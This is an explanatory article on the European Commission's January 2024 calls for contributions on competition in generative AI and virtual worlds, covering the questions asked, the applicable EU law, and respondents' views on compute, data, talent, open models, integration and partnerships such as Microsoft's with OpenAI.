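# The European Commission's January 2024 call for contributions on competition in generative AI

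## What the Commission asked in January 2024

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, enforces EU competition law, which bars companies from restricting competition or abusing their power over a market. Its Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition) does this work. On 9 January 2024 the Commission opened two calls for contributions, which are public invitations to send in written views. One was about competition in generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompt. The other was about virtual worlds, persistent and immersive digital environments where people meet, work, trade or play. Responding was voluntary, and a call of this kind does not end in a legal finding against anyone.

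### Four acts on one day

The European Commission's press release that day, *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024), also described three other steps. The Commission had sent requests for information to several large digital companies, which it did not name. These requests are formal letters asking a company for facts or documents, and a false answer can bring a fine. The Commission was also looking into partnerships in which a large technology company gives an AI developer money, computing power or distribution in return for access, rights or a stake, without buying it outright. And it was checking whether one such partnership, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, might be reviewable as a merger.

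The requests overlapped with the work on partnerships. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024) lists requests for information among the means DG Competition used to analyse these deals. The paper is a policy brief by the department's staff, not an official Commission position.

The Commission's check on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI drew wide press coverage. Confino (2024), in *The European bureaucrat who sends a chill through Big Tech*, put the investment at $13 billion. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that Microsoft had committed more than $10 billion in 2023 and had a non-voting position on OpenAI's board, but denied owning any portion of the company. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s OpenAI Ties Face Potential EU Merger Probe* (2024) traced the scrutiny to November 2023, when OpenAI dismissed and then re-hired its chief executive and the depth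 of its ties to Microsoft became clear. The law firm Bristows' *European Commission joins UK Competition and Markets Authority* reported that the British competition authority had already invited comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023. The Commission decided in the summer of 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

### The law behind them

EU lawyers refer to Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as antitrust law. The European Commission summarises Article 101 as prohibiting agreements between independent companies that restrict competition. The clearest example is a cartel, such as two AI developers agreeing on a common price per query. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, but dominance itself is lawful. The treaty (European Union, 2016) gives examples of abuse: unfair prices, limits on production or technical development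 that hurt consumers, unequal terms for equivalent deals, and forcing customers to take an unrelated extra. A dominant cloud company that rented chips to its own AI partner on far better terms than to the partner's rivals could break the rule on unequal terms. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) sets out the procedure for both articles. It puts the burden of proof on the authority that alleges an infringement and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's yearly turnover.

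Under merger control, the Commission reviews planned "concentrations" above certain worldwide and EU turnover thresholds, and it may forbid them or attach conditions, according to EUR-Lex's *Mergers*, a page of the EU's legal database. A concentration is a lasting change of control over a business. Under the definition reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*, control can come from shares, assets, contracts or any other means that make decisive influence possible. The Microsoft check made sense because, under this wide definition, a company with no vote on the board and, by its own account, no ownership could still have held control through contracts and money. A deal must also meet the turnover thresholds, and a promising start-up with little revenue will often fall below them.

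The Digital Markets Act, or DMA, requires neither an abuse nor a merger. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes fixed duties on gatekeepers, large platforms that the Commission designates because businesses depend on them to reach customers. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it meets three tests:

- a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same listed service on offer in at least three member states;
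- at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the Union;
- user numbers at that level in each of the last three years.

The services listed in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) include search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not generative AI. A chatbot therefore comes under the DMA only if it counts as one of the listed services or is a feature of one.

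### A call compared with a sector inquiry

The Commission also has a much stronger tool for studying a whole industry, the sector inquiry. According to the European Commission's *Sector inquiries*, it opens one when a market seems to be working badly and it suspects that companies breaking the competition rules are part of the reason. The signs it looks for include rigid prices and a lack of new entrants. Once an inquiry is open, officials can demand information, ask for all relevant agreements and inspect premises. The law firm Ashurst says inquiries usually take 18 months to two years, and notes that the one into pharmaceuticals began with dawn raids.

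The difference is mostly in the penalties. A company that ignores a simple request for information faces no fine, but one that answers falsely can be fined up to 1% of its turnover. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the same fine also applies to incomplete, late or missing answers, and the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Commission has been slow to use this power. In September 2025, HSF Kramer (2025) reported the first fine for an incomplete reply in an antitrust investigation, against a company called Eurofield.

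None of this applied to the calls. A company could stay silent, answer two questions out of twelve, or describe its own market favourably without being fined. The Commission could gather responses quickly, in a window of about nine weeks, and did not have to assert that anything was wrong. Such an assertion would have been awkward in early 2024, because companies and other stakeholders described generative AI to DG Competition as very dynamic, with many developers of different sizes, which is close to the opposite of what usually prompts a sector inquiry.

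### Why so early

The European Commission issued the calls because of its experience with older digital markets. *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI*, the text of the calls, lists network effects, a lack of multi-homing and "tipping" as features that can entrench a company's position and make harmful conduct hard to address afterwards.

A network effect arises when a service becomes more useful to each user as others join. A messaging app, for example, is little use to someone whose friends all use other apps, and hard to leave once those friends have joined. Multi-homing means using several competing services side by side, as a taxi driver does who keeps two ride-hailing apps open. Using only one is called single-homing, as when people carry one phone with one operating system, which most do. Single-homing makes it harder for a newcomer to win users, because it has to persuade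 them to replace their existing service rather than add a second. A market tips when one company's lead attracts so many further users that it takes most of the market. The economics consultancy Oxera (2021) describes positive network effects as the most common cause. According to *How Do We Stop Digital Market Monopolies?*, Eurasia Review's account of research by Özlem Bedre-Defolie and Rainer Nitsche, general search in Europe tipped to Google and many social media markets there tipped to Facebook.

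Antitrust law is poorly suited to this sequence. Article 102 applies only to a company that is already dominant, and by then its rivals may have gone. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, but only after a prima facie finding of infringement. Oxera discusses a German proposal that would, for this reason, let the authorities step in before a company becomes dominant. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (2024), Vestager, then the competition commissioner, drew the more modest conclusion that a regulator who wants to act quickly needs early information, because tipping points can come quickly.

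It was unclear whether generative AI would behave like search or social media. The opening recitals of the DMA, in the text from the Council of the European Union, attribute nearly the same features to large platforms, along with economies of scale that come from serving an additional user at almost no cost. That last feature applies poorly to generative AI, because every answer from a large model uses expensive computing. Kowalski and colleagues treat these running costs as a substantial difference from other digital markets, though one that also favours large companies. They also report that respondents and interviewees were unsure how strong network effects would be. A chatbot does not improve for one person merely because another uses it, so the effect would have to be indirect, for example through user feedback that improves the model or plug-ins that make the most popular chatbot even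 more attractive. Still, the argument for asking early does not depend on tipping being likely, because an unnecessary questionnaire does little harm and a market that has tipped is hard to reopen.

The Commission supported the calls with estimates that, in 2023, venture capital investment in AI in the EU exceeded €7.2 billion and the European virtual worlds market was worth more than €11 billion. The figures are not comparable, because the first measures a year's investment and the second the size of a market. The AI figure also covers far more than generative AI. Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI in the same year was larger than the estimate for all AI start-ups in the EU combined. Vestager said she wanted the new markets to stay competitive and nothing to stand in the way of businesses growing in them. She also promised to watch AI partnerships in case they "unduly distort market dynamics".

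### The twelve questions on generative AI

DG Competition first asked which inputs a company needs to build, train, deploy and distribute generative AI systems, and why each matters (question 1). It then asked what barriers hold back newcomers and growing firms, and which inputs those barriers relate to (question 2), and what makes a company successful in the field (question 3).

The list of questions does not name compute (the specialised chips, data centres and cloud capacity that AI models run on) or talent. Data is the only main input with its own question, so anyone who wanted to write about the scarcity of AI engineers had to do so under inputs or barriers. Complaints about salaries were therefore unprompted, which gives them some weight, but a reply that omits talent is little evidence that the respondent was unconcerned about it.

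In question 4, the Commission asked which competition issues would likely emerge in generative AI, and at which component. The wording presupposes that there will be issues, so a respondent who expected none had to dispute the premise. In question 5, it asked how generative AI would make money and which components would account for most of it. This bears on competition because profits tend to be concentrated where there are few rivals. If most of the revenue went to chipmakers or cloud companies, that would be a reason to look for a bottleneck there.

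In question 6 the Commission asked whether open-source systems compete effectively with proprietary ones. It did not define "open-source", and people use the term differently. Some mean models with public code, training data and trained parameters. Others include open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download even if the code and data stay secret. Two respondents could therefore give opposite answers while agreeing on the facts. Question 7 was about the role of data and the characteristics that make it useful. Question 8 was about interoperability, the ability of different products to exchange information and work together, and whether a lack of it threatens competition. Interoperability is lacking, for example, when a firm would have to rewrite its software to switch from one developer's model to another's.

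Questions 9 and 10 were the closest to the Commission's other work that day. In question 9 the Commission asked whether vertically integrated companies, those that supply several levels of the chain such as chips, cloud, models and applications, have an advantage over others. In question 10 it asked why large companies invest in or acquire small AI developers, and how this will affect competition. Outsiders could offer theories about the partnerships, and some could describe their effects first-hand. The companies themselves held the contracts, which the Commission could seek through its requests for information.

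In the last two questions, the Commission asked whether generative AI would make it necessary to adapt EU antitrust concepts (question 11) or antitrust investigation tools and practices (question 12). The concepts include dominance, and the tools include inspections. Both questions were limited to antitrust, which in EU usage excludes merger control. The Commission invited views on acquisitions in question 10, but it did not ask whether the merger thresholds should change or whether generative AI belonged on the DMA's list of services, though respondents were free to raise either point.

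The ten questions on virtual worlds followed a similar plan. The Commission asked about barriers to entry, the drivers of competition (such as data, hardware, intellectual property and payment fees), the key players, likely entrants over the next five to ten years, open standards versus proprietary technology, ways of making money from data, probable competition issues, and the same possible changes to antitrust concepts and tools. It also asked whether existing market power would carry over into the new markets. The generative AI list has no question that direct, and none about who the key players are. The virtual worlds list has no question about large companies' investments in small ones.

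### Rules of reply, and what the replies can prove

Contributors had until 11 March 2024 to email a PDF on either subject or both. The questions were "for orientation only". Contributions of more than 20 pages needed an executive summary. Contributors could ask for anonymity and submit a confidential version alongside a public one. The Commission planned to publish all relevant contributions and said it might hold a workshop in the second quarter of the year.

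A call like this can collect arguments, including mechanisms that officials had not thought of, and facts that they can then check. It is a poor way to measure how common a problem or opinion is, because respondents select themselves. The share of replies that complain about cloud prices, for example, is not evidence of the share of developers who find them too high. Large companies have the staff time to write a submission, but a start-up of ten people may not. A company can also reply both in its own name and through its trade association.

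Respondents also have interests. ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024), which the free-expression group sent with other civil society organisations three weeks into the call, urged the Commission to investigate Microsoft's latest investment. Video Games Europe, a trade body, answered that existing EU tools, including the DMA, were sufficient. Both positions were predictable, which doesn't make them wrong, but counting such replies for and against would not show which side is right. Points on which opponents agree are more useful, as are statements that run against the writer's own interest, such as a cloud company's admission that its customers find it hard to switch. This test is often worth applying because most of the replies on generative AI came from businesses.

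Publishing the replies lets rivals dispute one another's claims, though only those in the public versions. It helps less in tracing the policy brief back to its evidence, because Kowalski and colleagues drew on interviews and market investigations as well as the replies and the workshop. These additional sources made the brief better informed, but an outside reader often cannot tell whether a finding came from a public submission or a confidential conversation.

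## Who replied, and what they said about compute, data, talent and open models

DG Competition received about 120 contributions on generative AI and just over 50 on virtual worlds. According to Kowalski and colleagues, companies and business groups sent most of those on generative AI. The rest came from academics, policy groups, competition authorities and other regulators, civil society, government bodies and law firms. The contributions on virtual worlds came from a similar mix, along with some citizens. Kowalski and colleagues don't say how many came from each group.

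### The respondents

Several trade associations published their filings. Bitkom, which filed *Competition in GenAI* (2024), represents more than 2,200 digital companies, most of them German, including over 500 start-ups and almost all the global players. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies of all sizes, filed *Call for Contributions on Generative AI and Competition* (2024) and attached a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics. SIIA, which filed *Software & Information Industry Association Submission to the European Commission* (2024), has both cloud providers and academic publishers as members. Associations this broad have members on both sides of many disputes, so their filings are cautious. Bitkom, for example, declined to be specific when asked why large companies invest in small AI developers.

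Two think tanks came to different conclusions. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission’s Directorate General for Competition on Virtual Worlds* covered both calls and found almost nothing to worry about in either field. Küsters and Kullas (2024), in *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the German think tank cep, saw real risks in some parts of the industry and none yet in others. Besides ARTICLE 19 and its partners, civil society respondents included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, which submitted *Competition in Generative AI* (2024). The European Broadcasting Union, or EBU (2024), presented the position of public service media. Academic contributions included *Competition and Generative AI* (2024), a George Washington University working paper that deals with the role of data.

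It is harder to tell which of the large technology companies and AI labs replied. OpenAI met Olivier Guersent, then head of DG Competition, on 21 March 2024, ten days after the deadline, according to a request for the meeting's minutes (da Silva, 2025, *Meeting with OpenAI 21 March 2024*). The meeting does not show whether OpenAI also replied to the call. Companies could reply anonymously or let their associations reply for them, so a missing name is weak evidence that a company did not contribute.

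### Compute

Respondents disagreed most about compute. The Future of Life Institute called the chip market almost a monopoly and the cloud market more like an oligopoly, in which a few companies make most of the sales. It put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors (GPUs) at 90%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had 56% of the world market for contract chipmaking. In cloud computing, Amazon had 31%, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%, together two thirds of the market. Many developers train their models with CUDA, an Nvidia programming platform that requires Nvidia's chips, so they have to change their software to try a rival's chip.

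The cloud shares cover the whole cloud infrastructure market, not only the part that AI developers use, so they are an imperfect guide to who controls AI computing capacity. SIIA argued for an even broader comparison, saying that the cloud is only one part of the IT industry and made up no more than 15% of global IT spending in 2021. But the wider IT industry includes ordinary office servers, which AI developers cannot use to train large models.

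SIIA's better argument was that the cloud lowers the cost of entry. A start-up can rent chips and pay only for what it uses, while the provider bears the risk of building too much capacity. SIIA added that Amazon's share of spending on cloud infrastructure fell from 45% in 2019 to 39% in 2021, and that prices generally fell between 2013 and 2018. These are signs of competition, but they date from before the rush for AI chips. SIIA also argued that switching is common, citing a survey in which 81% of public cloud customers used two or more providers. But a customer can use several providers and still find it very hard to move an existing system from one to another. Kowalski and colleagues concluded that switching remained difficult because of free credits, discounts for committed spending, software licences and poor interoperability.

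SIIA largely agreed with the Future of Life Institute about chips. It said that a handful of companies dominate that layer and that a new chip plant costs tens of billions of euros. Agreement between such different respondents makes the concentration in chips one of the consultation's firmer findings, although SIIA's cloud members had little to lose by conceding the point, since they buy these chips themselves.

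CCIA Europe saw lively competition at every level and no immediate sign that developers lacked inputs. It drew its evidence from *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the Copenhagen Economics study by Abecasis, De Michiel and colleagues (2024). The study cited a count of more than 250 foundation models, the large general models on which developers build applications, and said a third of these had launched since August 2023. It also reported that more than 13 generative AI firms were worth at least $1 billion each, and that venture capital had grown almost fivefold in a year, to €20 billion.

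The number of models shows that many developers could get enough chips to train a model, but not that they could match the leaders. The venture capital shows that start-ups could pay for compute, but also how much money they needed. It is also unclear where the money went. Project DISCO's *Generative AI* says the €20 billion was available to European companies, but the study's own summary names no region.

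Abecasis and colleagues, in a study for CCIA Europe, wrote that GPUs were in short supply and that inputs might become harder to get. CCIA Europe was less careful in its press release, *Generative AI Thriving in Competitive EU Market, New Study Finds*, which presented the study as finding no competition issues "whatsoever" that would justify regulation. A second study for the association, RBB's *Prompt (market) response* (2025), also found no evidence that the feared problems were likely to arise, but it is weak confirmation because CCIA Europe funded both studies.

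ITIF estimated that training GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, cost under $50 million, based on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for about 2,300 hours at a rental price of less than a dollar per chip per hour. It did not consider this a barrier for a company in this business. The estimate leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and the cost of serving users, and it assumes that a newcomer could find 25,000 chips available for three months. Küsters and Kullas thought compute carried more than negligible risks because of high demand, too few suppliers, high switching costs and growing vertical integration.

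Kowalski and colleagues agreed with those who saw a bottleneck. At the end of 2023, the wait for an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, was nearly 12 months. They put the wait in 2024 at three to four months, although an April news report they cite put it at 8 to 12 weeks. Each chip still cost up to $30,000 or $40,000, and a developer needs thousands. Buying 5,000 at $30,000 each would cost $150 million, excluding electricity. Another report they cite put the price of a competing AMD chip at $10,000 to $15,000. If buyers queued for Nvidia's chips at two or three times the price, AMD's chip was not a full substitute, which fits the account of CUDA.

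The shortage of H100s eased, but demand for AI chips kept growing. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. AI data centres have also made memory chips scarce, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026).

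### The cost of each answer

A language model costs money to train and, unlike most software, also costs a noticeable amount each time someone uses it. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chips carry out calculations with the model's parameters, often billions of them. Longer answers therefore use more chip time and electricity.

As an example, Abecasis and colleagues asked a model from the French developer Mistral to describe the physics of a hypothetical time machine, with sources. The exchange used 898 tokens and was priced at €0.01, which is not what it cost Mistral to run. At that price, a company buying a million such answers a day would pay about €3.65 million a year.

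Kowalski and colleagues called these running costs very high, while the Future of Life Institute called them relatively low. They may have had different comparisons in mind, since a cent is a lot compared with the cost of serving a web page but very little compared with the cost of training the model. Both thought that the cost structure favours large companies, but for different reasons. If running costs are low, the company with the most users spreads its training costs across more people than its rivals do, whereas if they are high, a start-up can run out of money because its product becomes popular.

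The EU had put eight public supercomputers into service by September 2024 and was opening them to start-ups. They make training cheaper, but a company also needs somewhere to run its model for customers every day. Smaller models could help more with this, because some of them run on the user's own phone or tablet.

### Data

Developers first train a model on a vast body of general material, much of it from the open web, then fine-tune it, usually on smaller and more specialised datasets. Kowalski and colleagues reported that high-quality data for the first stage was very costly and seemed limited in supply. One reason was uncertainty about copyright. EU law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, but rights holders can opt out unless the mining is for scientific research. Another reason was that licensing deals with publishers and news outlets cost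 too much for start-ups without funding from a large platform. Many developers also use synthetic data (AI-generated text or images), but respondents generally thought it could not fully replace real data.

ITIF called worries about data speculative because OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had all built leading models without the user data of a social media company. This is a good argument against the idea that only a company like Meta has enough data, but a weaker guide to what later entrants face. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the leaders collected their data while it was free and easy to get, and that website owners had since begun to restrict access or ask for payment. It added that Google and Microsoft can use their search indexes to pick out the useful parts of the public web. Küsters and Kullas saw no competition problem in training data yet but wanted the Commission to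 watch exclusive licences with media companies, which prevent rivals from getting the material at any price.

The EBU, whose members own large archives of programmes and news, stressed distribution in its public summary rather than payment for training data. It said chatbots and virtual assistants could become the place where people get their news and entertainment, which would strengthen the platforms' position between broadcasters and their audiences. The Future of Life Institute said publishers could be hurt when a search engine uses their work to answer a question on its own page, because readers then have less reason to visit their sites.

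Respondents also disagreed about whether a popular model improves because it is popular. The argument for such a feedback loop has four steps:

1. People use a chatbot and leave traces, such as corrections, ratings, follow-up questions and uploaded files.
2. The developer collects this material and removes what is useless or unsafe.
3. It uses the rest to fine-tune the model, plan the next one or learn what users want.
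4. The better product attracts more users, who leave more traces and bring in revenue for chips, data and staff.

The argument is weakest between the second step and the third. Developers cannot keep adding new data to the main training run, because repeating that run takes too much time and money. The Future of Life Institute accepted that conversations do not automatically train the model, but argued that even aggregate knowledge of what users do is an advantage. It also thought European companies building on an American model would miss out because they could not use their customers' feedback to improve the underlying model. Kowalski and colleagues thought feedback could still help significantly, but neither they nor the Future of Life Institute estimated by how much. If a few thousand careful corrections are worth nearly as much as a hundred million conversations, a small company can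 buy the corrections it needs, and the loop is not much of a barrier to competition.

### Talent

Even respondents who saw few other problems agreed that skilled people were scarce. SIIA wrote that only a limited number of people can build a really good model. According to Kowalski and colleagues, start-ups can attract staff by offering shares, but some respondents found it hard to compete with the pay and conditions at large companies, especially American ones. The Future of Life Institute wrote that engineers at OpenAI earn up to $800,000 a year. It also worried about universities, which produced three leading models in 2022 while industry produced 32.

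ITIF disagreed that talent was a barrier and gave the example of Mistral, which had built industry-leading models with fewer than 50 employees. But a company that needs few people may still struggle to hire them. If 50 people are enough, each is worth a great deal to a rival, so one would expect high salaries.

The replies did not point to widespread use of non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. This is encouraging, because new labs can draw staff and founders from large ones. But the evidence is thin, since the Commission did not ask about employment contracts. Free movement also lets a large company hire away a start-up's best people. SIIA thought labour and immigration law would deal with the talent shortage better than competition law. Competition authorities can still act directly against companies that agree not to hire each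 other's staff.

### Open models

Kowalski and colleagues distinguished four degrees of openness, and Abecasis and colleagues gave examples that fit them.

| Degree of openness | What outsiders get | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Source code, trained parameters and training data | BLOOM |
| Partially open | Trained parameters, but not the source code | Meta's Llama |
| Closed source | Answers only, through an API (a connection for other companies' software) | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
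| Fully closed | Nothing | BloombergGPT |

ITIF called Llama open source and argued that open models compete effectively with proprietary ones. The Future of Life Institute said Llama 2 was not open source. Meta had not published the training data, and its licence barred developers from using the model to improve other language models. App developers with more than 700 million monthly users also had to ask Meta for permission, which it could refuse. These terms restrict the companies most able to challenge Meta, but hardly affect a small company that wants to build a customer service tool.

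Bitkom saw no systematic difference in performance between open and proprietary models. It said that open licences and APIs let newcomers enter and grow quickly, but that newcomers struggle to catch up with existing developers without relying on them. Open-weight models spare a company the cost of the main training run. This greatly lowers the barrier for companies that adapt models, but much less for those that want to train their own, which still need chips, data and engineers. The Future of Life Institute noted that a company cannot undo the original developer's basic data and design choices by fine-tuning. It added that even the leading open models ran on the clouds of large companies: Llama 2 on Microsoft's, Falcon 180B on Amazon's and Mistral's Mixtral on Google's.

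Open models can still put pressure on companies that train their own, because few customers will pay much for a model that is only slightly better than a free one. The strength of that pressure depends on the gap in quality. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months. A European company can therefore adapt a fairly recent model without paying for its training, but it depends on the developer being willing to keep releasing new ones.

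### Virtual worlds

The replies on virtual worlds raised some of the same worries about a much smaller market. Contributors told DG Competition that companies with power over headsets, app stores or social media could extend it to virtual worlds, and named Meta, which combines all three. They expected strong network effects, with developers following users to the largest platforms. People who have bought virtual goods may also be reluctant to leave a platform if they cannot take the goods with them. Many contributors therefore wanted interoperability, so that an avatar or a digital model of a factory could move between platforms, and several wanted a wider DMA with lower thresholds. Supporters of closed systems said these can be safer and better tailored to their users. Video Games Europe welcomed voluntary standards but warned that compulsory interoperability could damage products that were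 still taking shape, and said it was too early to tell which ones consumers would want. ITIF agreed that it was too early and said that no company had enough market power to distort competition. ITIF's figures show that Meta, Sony and HTC sold 20.3 million headsets between 2016 and 2021, against 232 million iPhones sold in 2023 alone. The headset market is small by that comparison, but Meta's Quest 2 made up three quarters of those headset sales.

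## What the replies said about vertical integration, partnerships and the law

Microsoft told the Commission that only Google was vertically integrated at every level of generative AI, from chips to a mobile app store, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Microsoft argued that this gave Google an advantage no other company could match alone, and that everyone else had to rely on partnerships. Google designs its own AI chips, which Microsoft expected to help it for years. Google can also train its models on its search index and on YouTube, which by Microsoft's estimate hosts 14 billion videos that other developers cannot use. Microsoft also said that Google and Apple could build on their voice assistants, Google Assistant and Siri, to become leaders in generative AI.

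A Google spokesperson responded in a press statement that they hoped the Commission would look at companies that were less open than Google Cloud or that "have a long history of locking-in customers" and were now doing the same with AI. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson did not dispute that Google was integrated at every level.

Microsoft and Google both had something to gain. The Commission was already examining Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and if partnerships are the only way to compete with Google, that investment looks good for competition. Google had the smallest of the three large cloud businesses, so it stood to win customers if leaving Microsoft and Amazon became easier.

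Microsoft's description of Google was fair, though. The Future of Life Institute, which was also very critical of Microsoft, found Google at every level of the chain too. But "everyone else" covers very different companies. Microsoft already owned a large cloud, an operating system, office software and a search engine. ICC's *Response to the European Commission's call for contributions* (2024), which the International Chamber of Commerce filed on behalf of business, also lists Microsoft among the companies developing their own AI chips. A start-up needs partners for almost everything, while Microsoft needed OpenAI mainly for a leading model.

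### How integration could harm rivals

Integration becomes a competition problem when a company uses one part of its business to shut rivals out of another, a practice competition lawyers call foreclosure. The company can refuse to supply something rivals need, or supply a worse version. The AI Now Institute and seven other civil society groups, in a joint reply, gave the example of a cloud provider that slows down an AI developer it sees as a threat. A model developer could also limit other companies to basic queries while its own applications use everything the model can do. Amazon already had this conflict of interest, because it rented computing power to Anthropic, Stability AI and AI21 while offering its own models to the same customers.

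The replies contained few actual cases. Both the joint reply and the Future of Life Institute cited press reports that Microsoft had threatened to cut other search engines off from its Bing index if they used it for AI chat products. Microsoft would then be refusing access to its own index while complaining about Google's, but a press report of a threat is weak evidence of harm.

A company can also favour its own products (self-preferencing), for example by ranking its own model first in its cloud catalogue. Or it can bundle products, so that a rival has to compete with the whole package. The joint reply cited a report that Microsoft was tying certain security features of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, to a subscription to its cloud. A customer who already pays for the cloud then has less reason to try another assistant, even a better one.

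Prices can have the same effect. In a margin squeeze, an integrated company charges rivals so much for an input, and customers so little for the final product, that an efficient rival cannot make a profit. Suppose the company sells computing power to a rival at 8 per unit of service. The rival's other costs are 2, so each unit costs it 10. If the integrated company sells its own application at 9, the rival loses 1 on every unit by matching that price.

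The rival's loss alone does not make the squeeze unlawful. The company must also be dominant, and the usual test in EU law is whether its own application business could make a profit if it paid 8 for computing power. If that business had other costs of 2, it could not make a profit. If its other costs were 0.5, it would earn 0.5 per unit, and the rival would be losing money because it was less efficient.

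A squeeze can also reduce the profits of the company behind it. If computing power costs the company 5 to produce, it earns 3 on each unit it sells to the rival but only 2 on each unit of its own application, so it makes 1 less in profit on every customer it takes from the rival. This makes sense only if the company expects to raise its price later or wants to protect another part of its business.

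### The case for integration

In the same example, integration can be good for customers. The application costs the integrated company 7 to supply and sells at 9, while a rival that pays 8 for computing power cannot charge less than 10 without a loss. Customers save money as long as the price stays at 9 after the rival leaves the market.

ITIF argued that companies integrate to become more efficient, and that the larger scale helps them recover high fixed costs. It also denied that integrated companies necessarily have an advantage, since each large company had chosen a different mix of activities. Meta built models but sold no cloud services, for example, while Amazon sold cloud services but, according to ITIF, was not building large language models. The Amazon example was wrong, because Amazon was developing its own family of models, called Titan, as Küsters and Kullas noted. They compared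 this with Amazon's marketplace, where Amazon competes with the sellers who depend on it.

ICC, a business lobby, claimed that no company controlled any component of generative AI, and that even integrated companies needed others for key inputs. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's share of the chip market. The second is true of most companies, though less so of Google. But ICC accepted that integration can create an advantage that rivals find hard to copy, and it wanted authorities to stop integrated companies from denying or degrading access. So ICC and the civil society groups agreed on how integration could cause harm, but disagreed about how likely that was.

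ITIF wanted enforcement to wait for specific evidence that a company's conduct had harmed consumers. This protects companies from punishment for things they might never do. But a start-up may be unable to prove why its computing jobs run slowly, and may not want to accuse its only supplier.

### Partnerships

Microsoft defended partnerships by citing three start-ups. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, Salesforce and Nvidia had invested in Canada's Cohere, and Microsoft had invested €15 million in France's Mistral. Such deals give a start-up money, computing power and a route to the larger company's customers. Microsoft argued that they also keep companies from having to integrate in ways that would harm competition. ICC added that a partner that builds a start-up's model into its own products often develops its own improvements. ITIF added that the prospect of a lucrative buyout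 encourages investors to fund start-ups.

ITIF also cited some evidence that the partnered companies were competing. Anthropic's Claude could take in 200,000 tokens at once, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 128,000 and Google's Gemini up to a million, while the price of a chat subscription stayed at $20 a month. This is good evidence of rivalry between start-ups with different backers, but weaker evidence of rivalry between a start-up and its own backer, which was the civil society groups' concern.

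Their joint reply argued that a partnership weakens competition from both sides, because the start-up risks losing money and computing power if it competes too hard with its partner, and the partner does not want to damage its investment. The groups described the deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic as lopsided, because the large company got privileged or exclusive access to the technology and some influence over decisions. The best counterargument is that some of these start-ups would not have been competing at all without a partner, and a weakened competitor is better than none. But a start-up with several investors, or one free to switch cloud providers, would be better for competition than one tied to a single partner.

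The start-ups in Microsoft's examples were also less dependent on a single backer than OpenAI, whose deal with Microsoft the Commission was checking. Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral was small beside the €385 million Mistral had raised elsewhere, and Anthropic and Cohere each had more than one large backer. OpenAI had taken more than $10 billion from Microsoft and had to use its cloud. The Future of Life Institute still saw the Mistral deal as a hedge for Microsoft in case open models overtook OpenAI's. It concluded that European AI start-ups of a certain size can survive only with money from the largest platforms, though the €385 million suggests that Mistral had other options.

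The separate January submission from ARTICLE 19 and its partners argued that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI went well beyond its investment, because Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, appeared to have privileged access to its technology, and could attend board meetings as an observer. The groups also asked the Commission to look for a "reverse killer acquisition", in which an investor stops developing its own product because it can use the start-up's. In an ordinary killer acquisition, a company buys a rival and shuts down the rival's product.

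ARTICLE 19 and its partners' main evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI was its response when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft reportedly pressed the board to reverse its decision and offered jobs to Altman and every other employee, and the board gave way. This showed that Microsoft had a lot of influence, but it is weaker evidence of control. The board had been able to dismiss Altman, and the job offer was a threat only because the staff were willing to leave. They also cited the German competition authority, which concluded in September 2023 that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence over OpenAI as early as 2019. The authority could not review the deal because it did not meet the German conditions for notification.

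Küsters and Kullas went further and treated Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral as a single "undertaking", the EU law term for one economic unit. This is hard to justify for Mistral, because Microsoft's investment had not yet given Microsoft any ownership of the company. It also conflicts with their suggestion to use Article 101 against these partnerships, because Article 101 cannot apply within a single undertaking. The January submission handled this better, arguing that merger law applied if Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and that their agreement might break Article 101 if the two were separate.

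Concern about partnerships extended beyond the industry's critics. CCIA Europe said that deals between large cloud providers and AI start-ups serve an important purpose but need careful assessment. Depending on their design, they could raise competition concerns, particularly if a large company used some existing market power to gain an advantage in another market. This concession is notable because the association saw no other signs of trouble, though it may have suited members who compete with the partners. Project DISCO, a blog run by the same association, recommended non-exclusive partnerships, so both sides could treat exclusivity as a warning sign.

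Microsoft's deal with OpenAI looks better on that test than it did in 2024. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025, and it lost its right of first refusal on new computing contracts under an agreement the two companies announced that October. But OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft's investment became a stake of about 27% in the restructured company.

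### Switching between models and clouds

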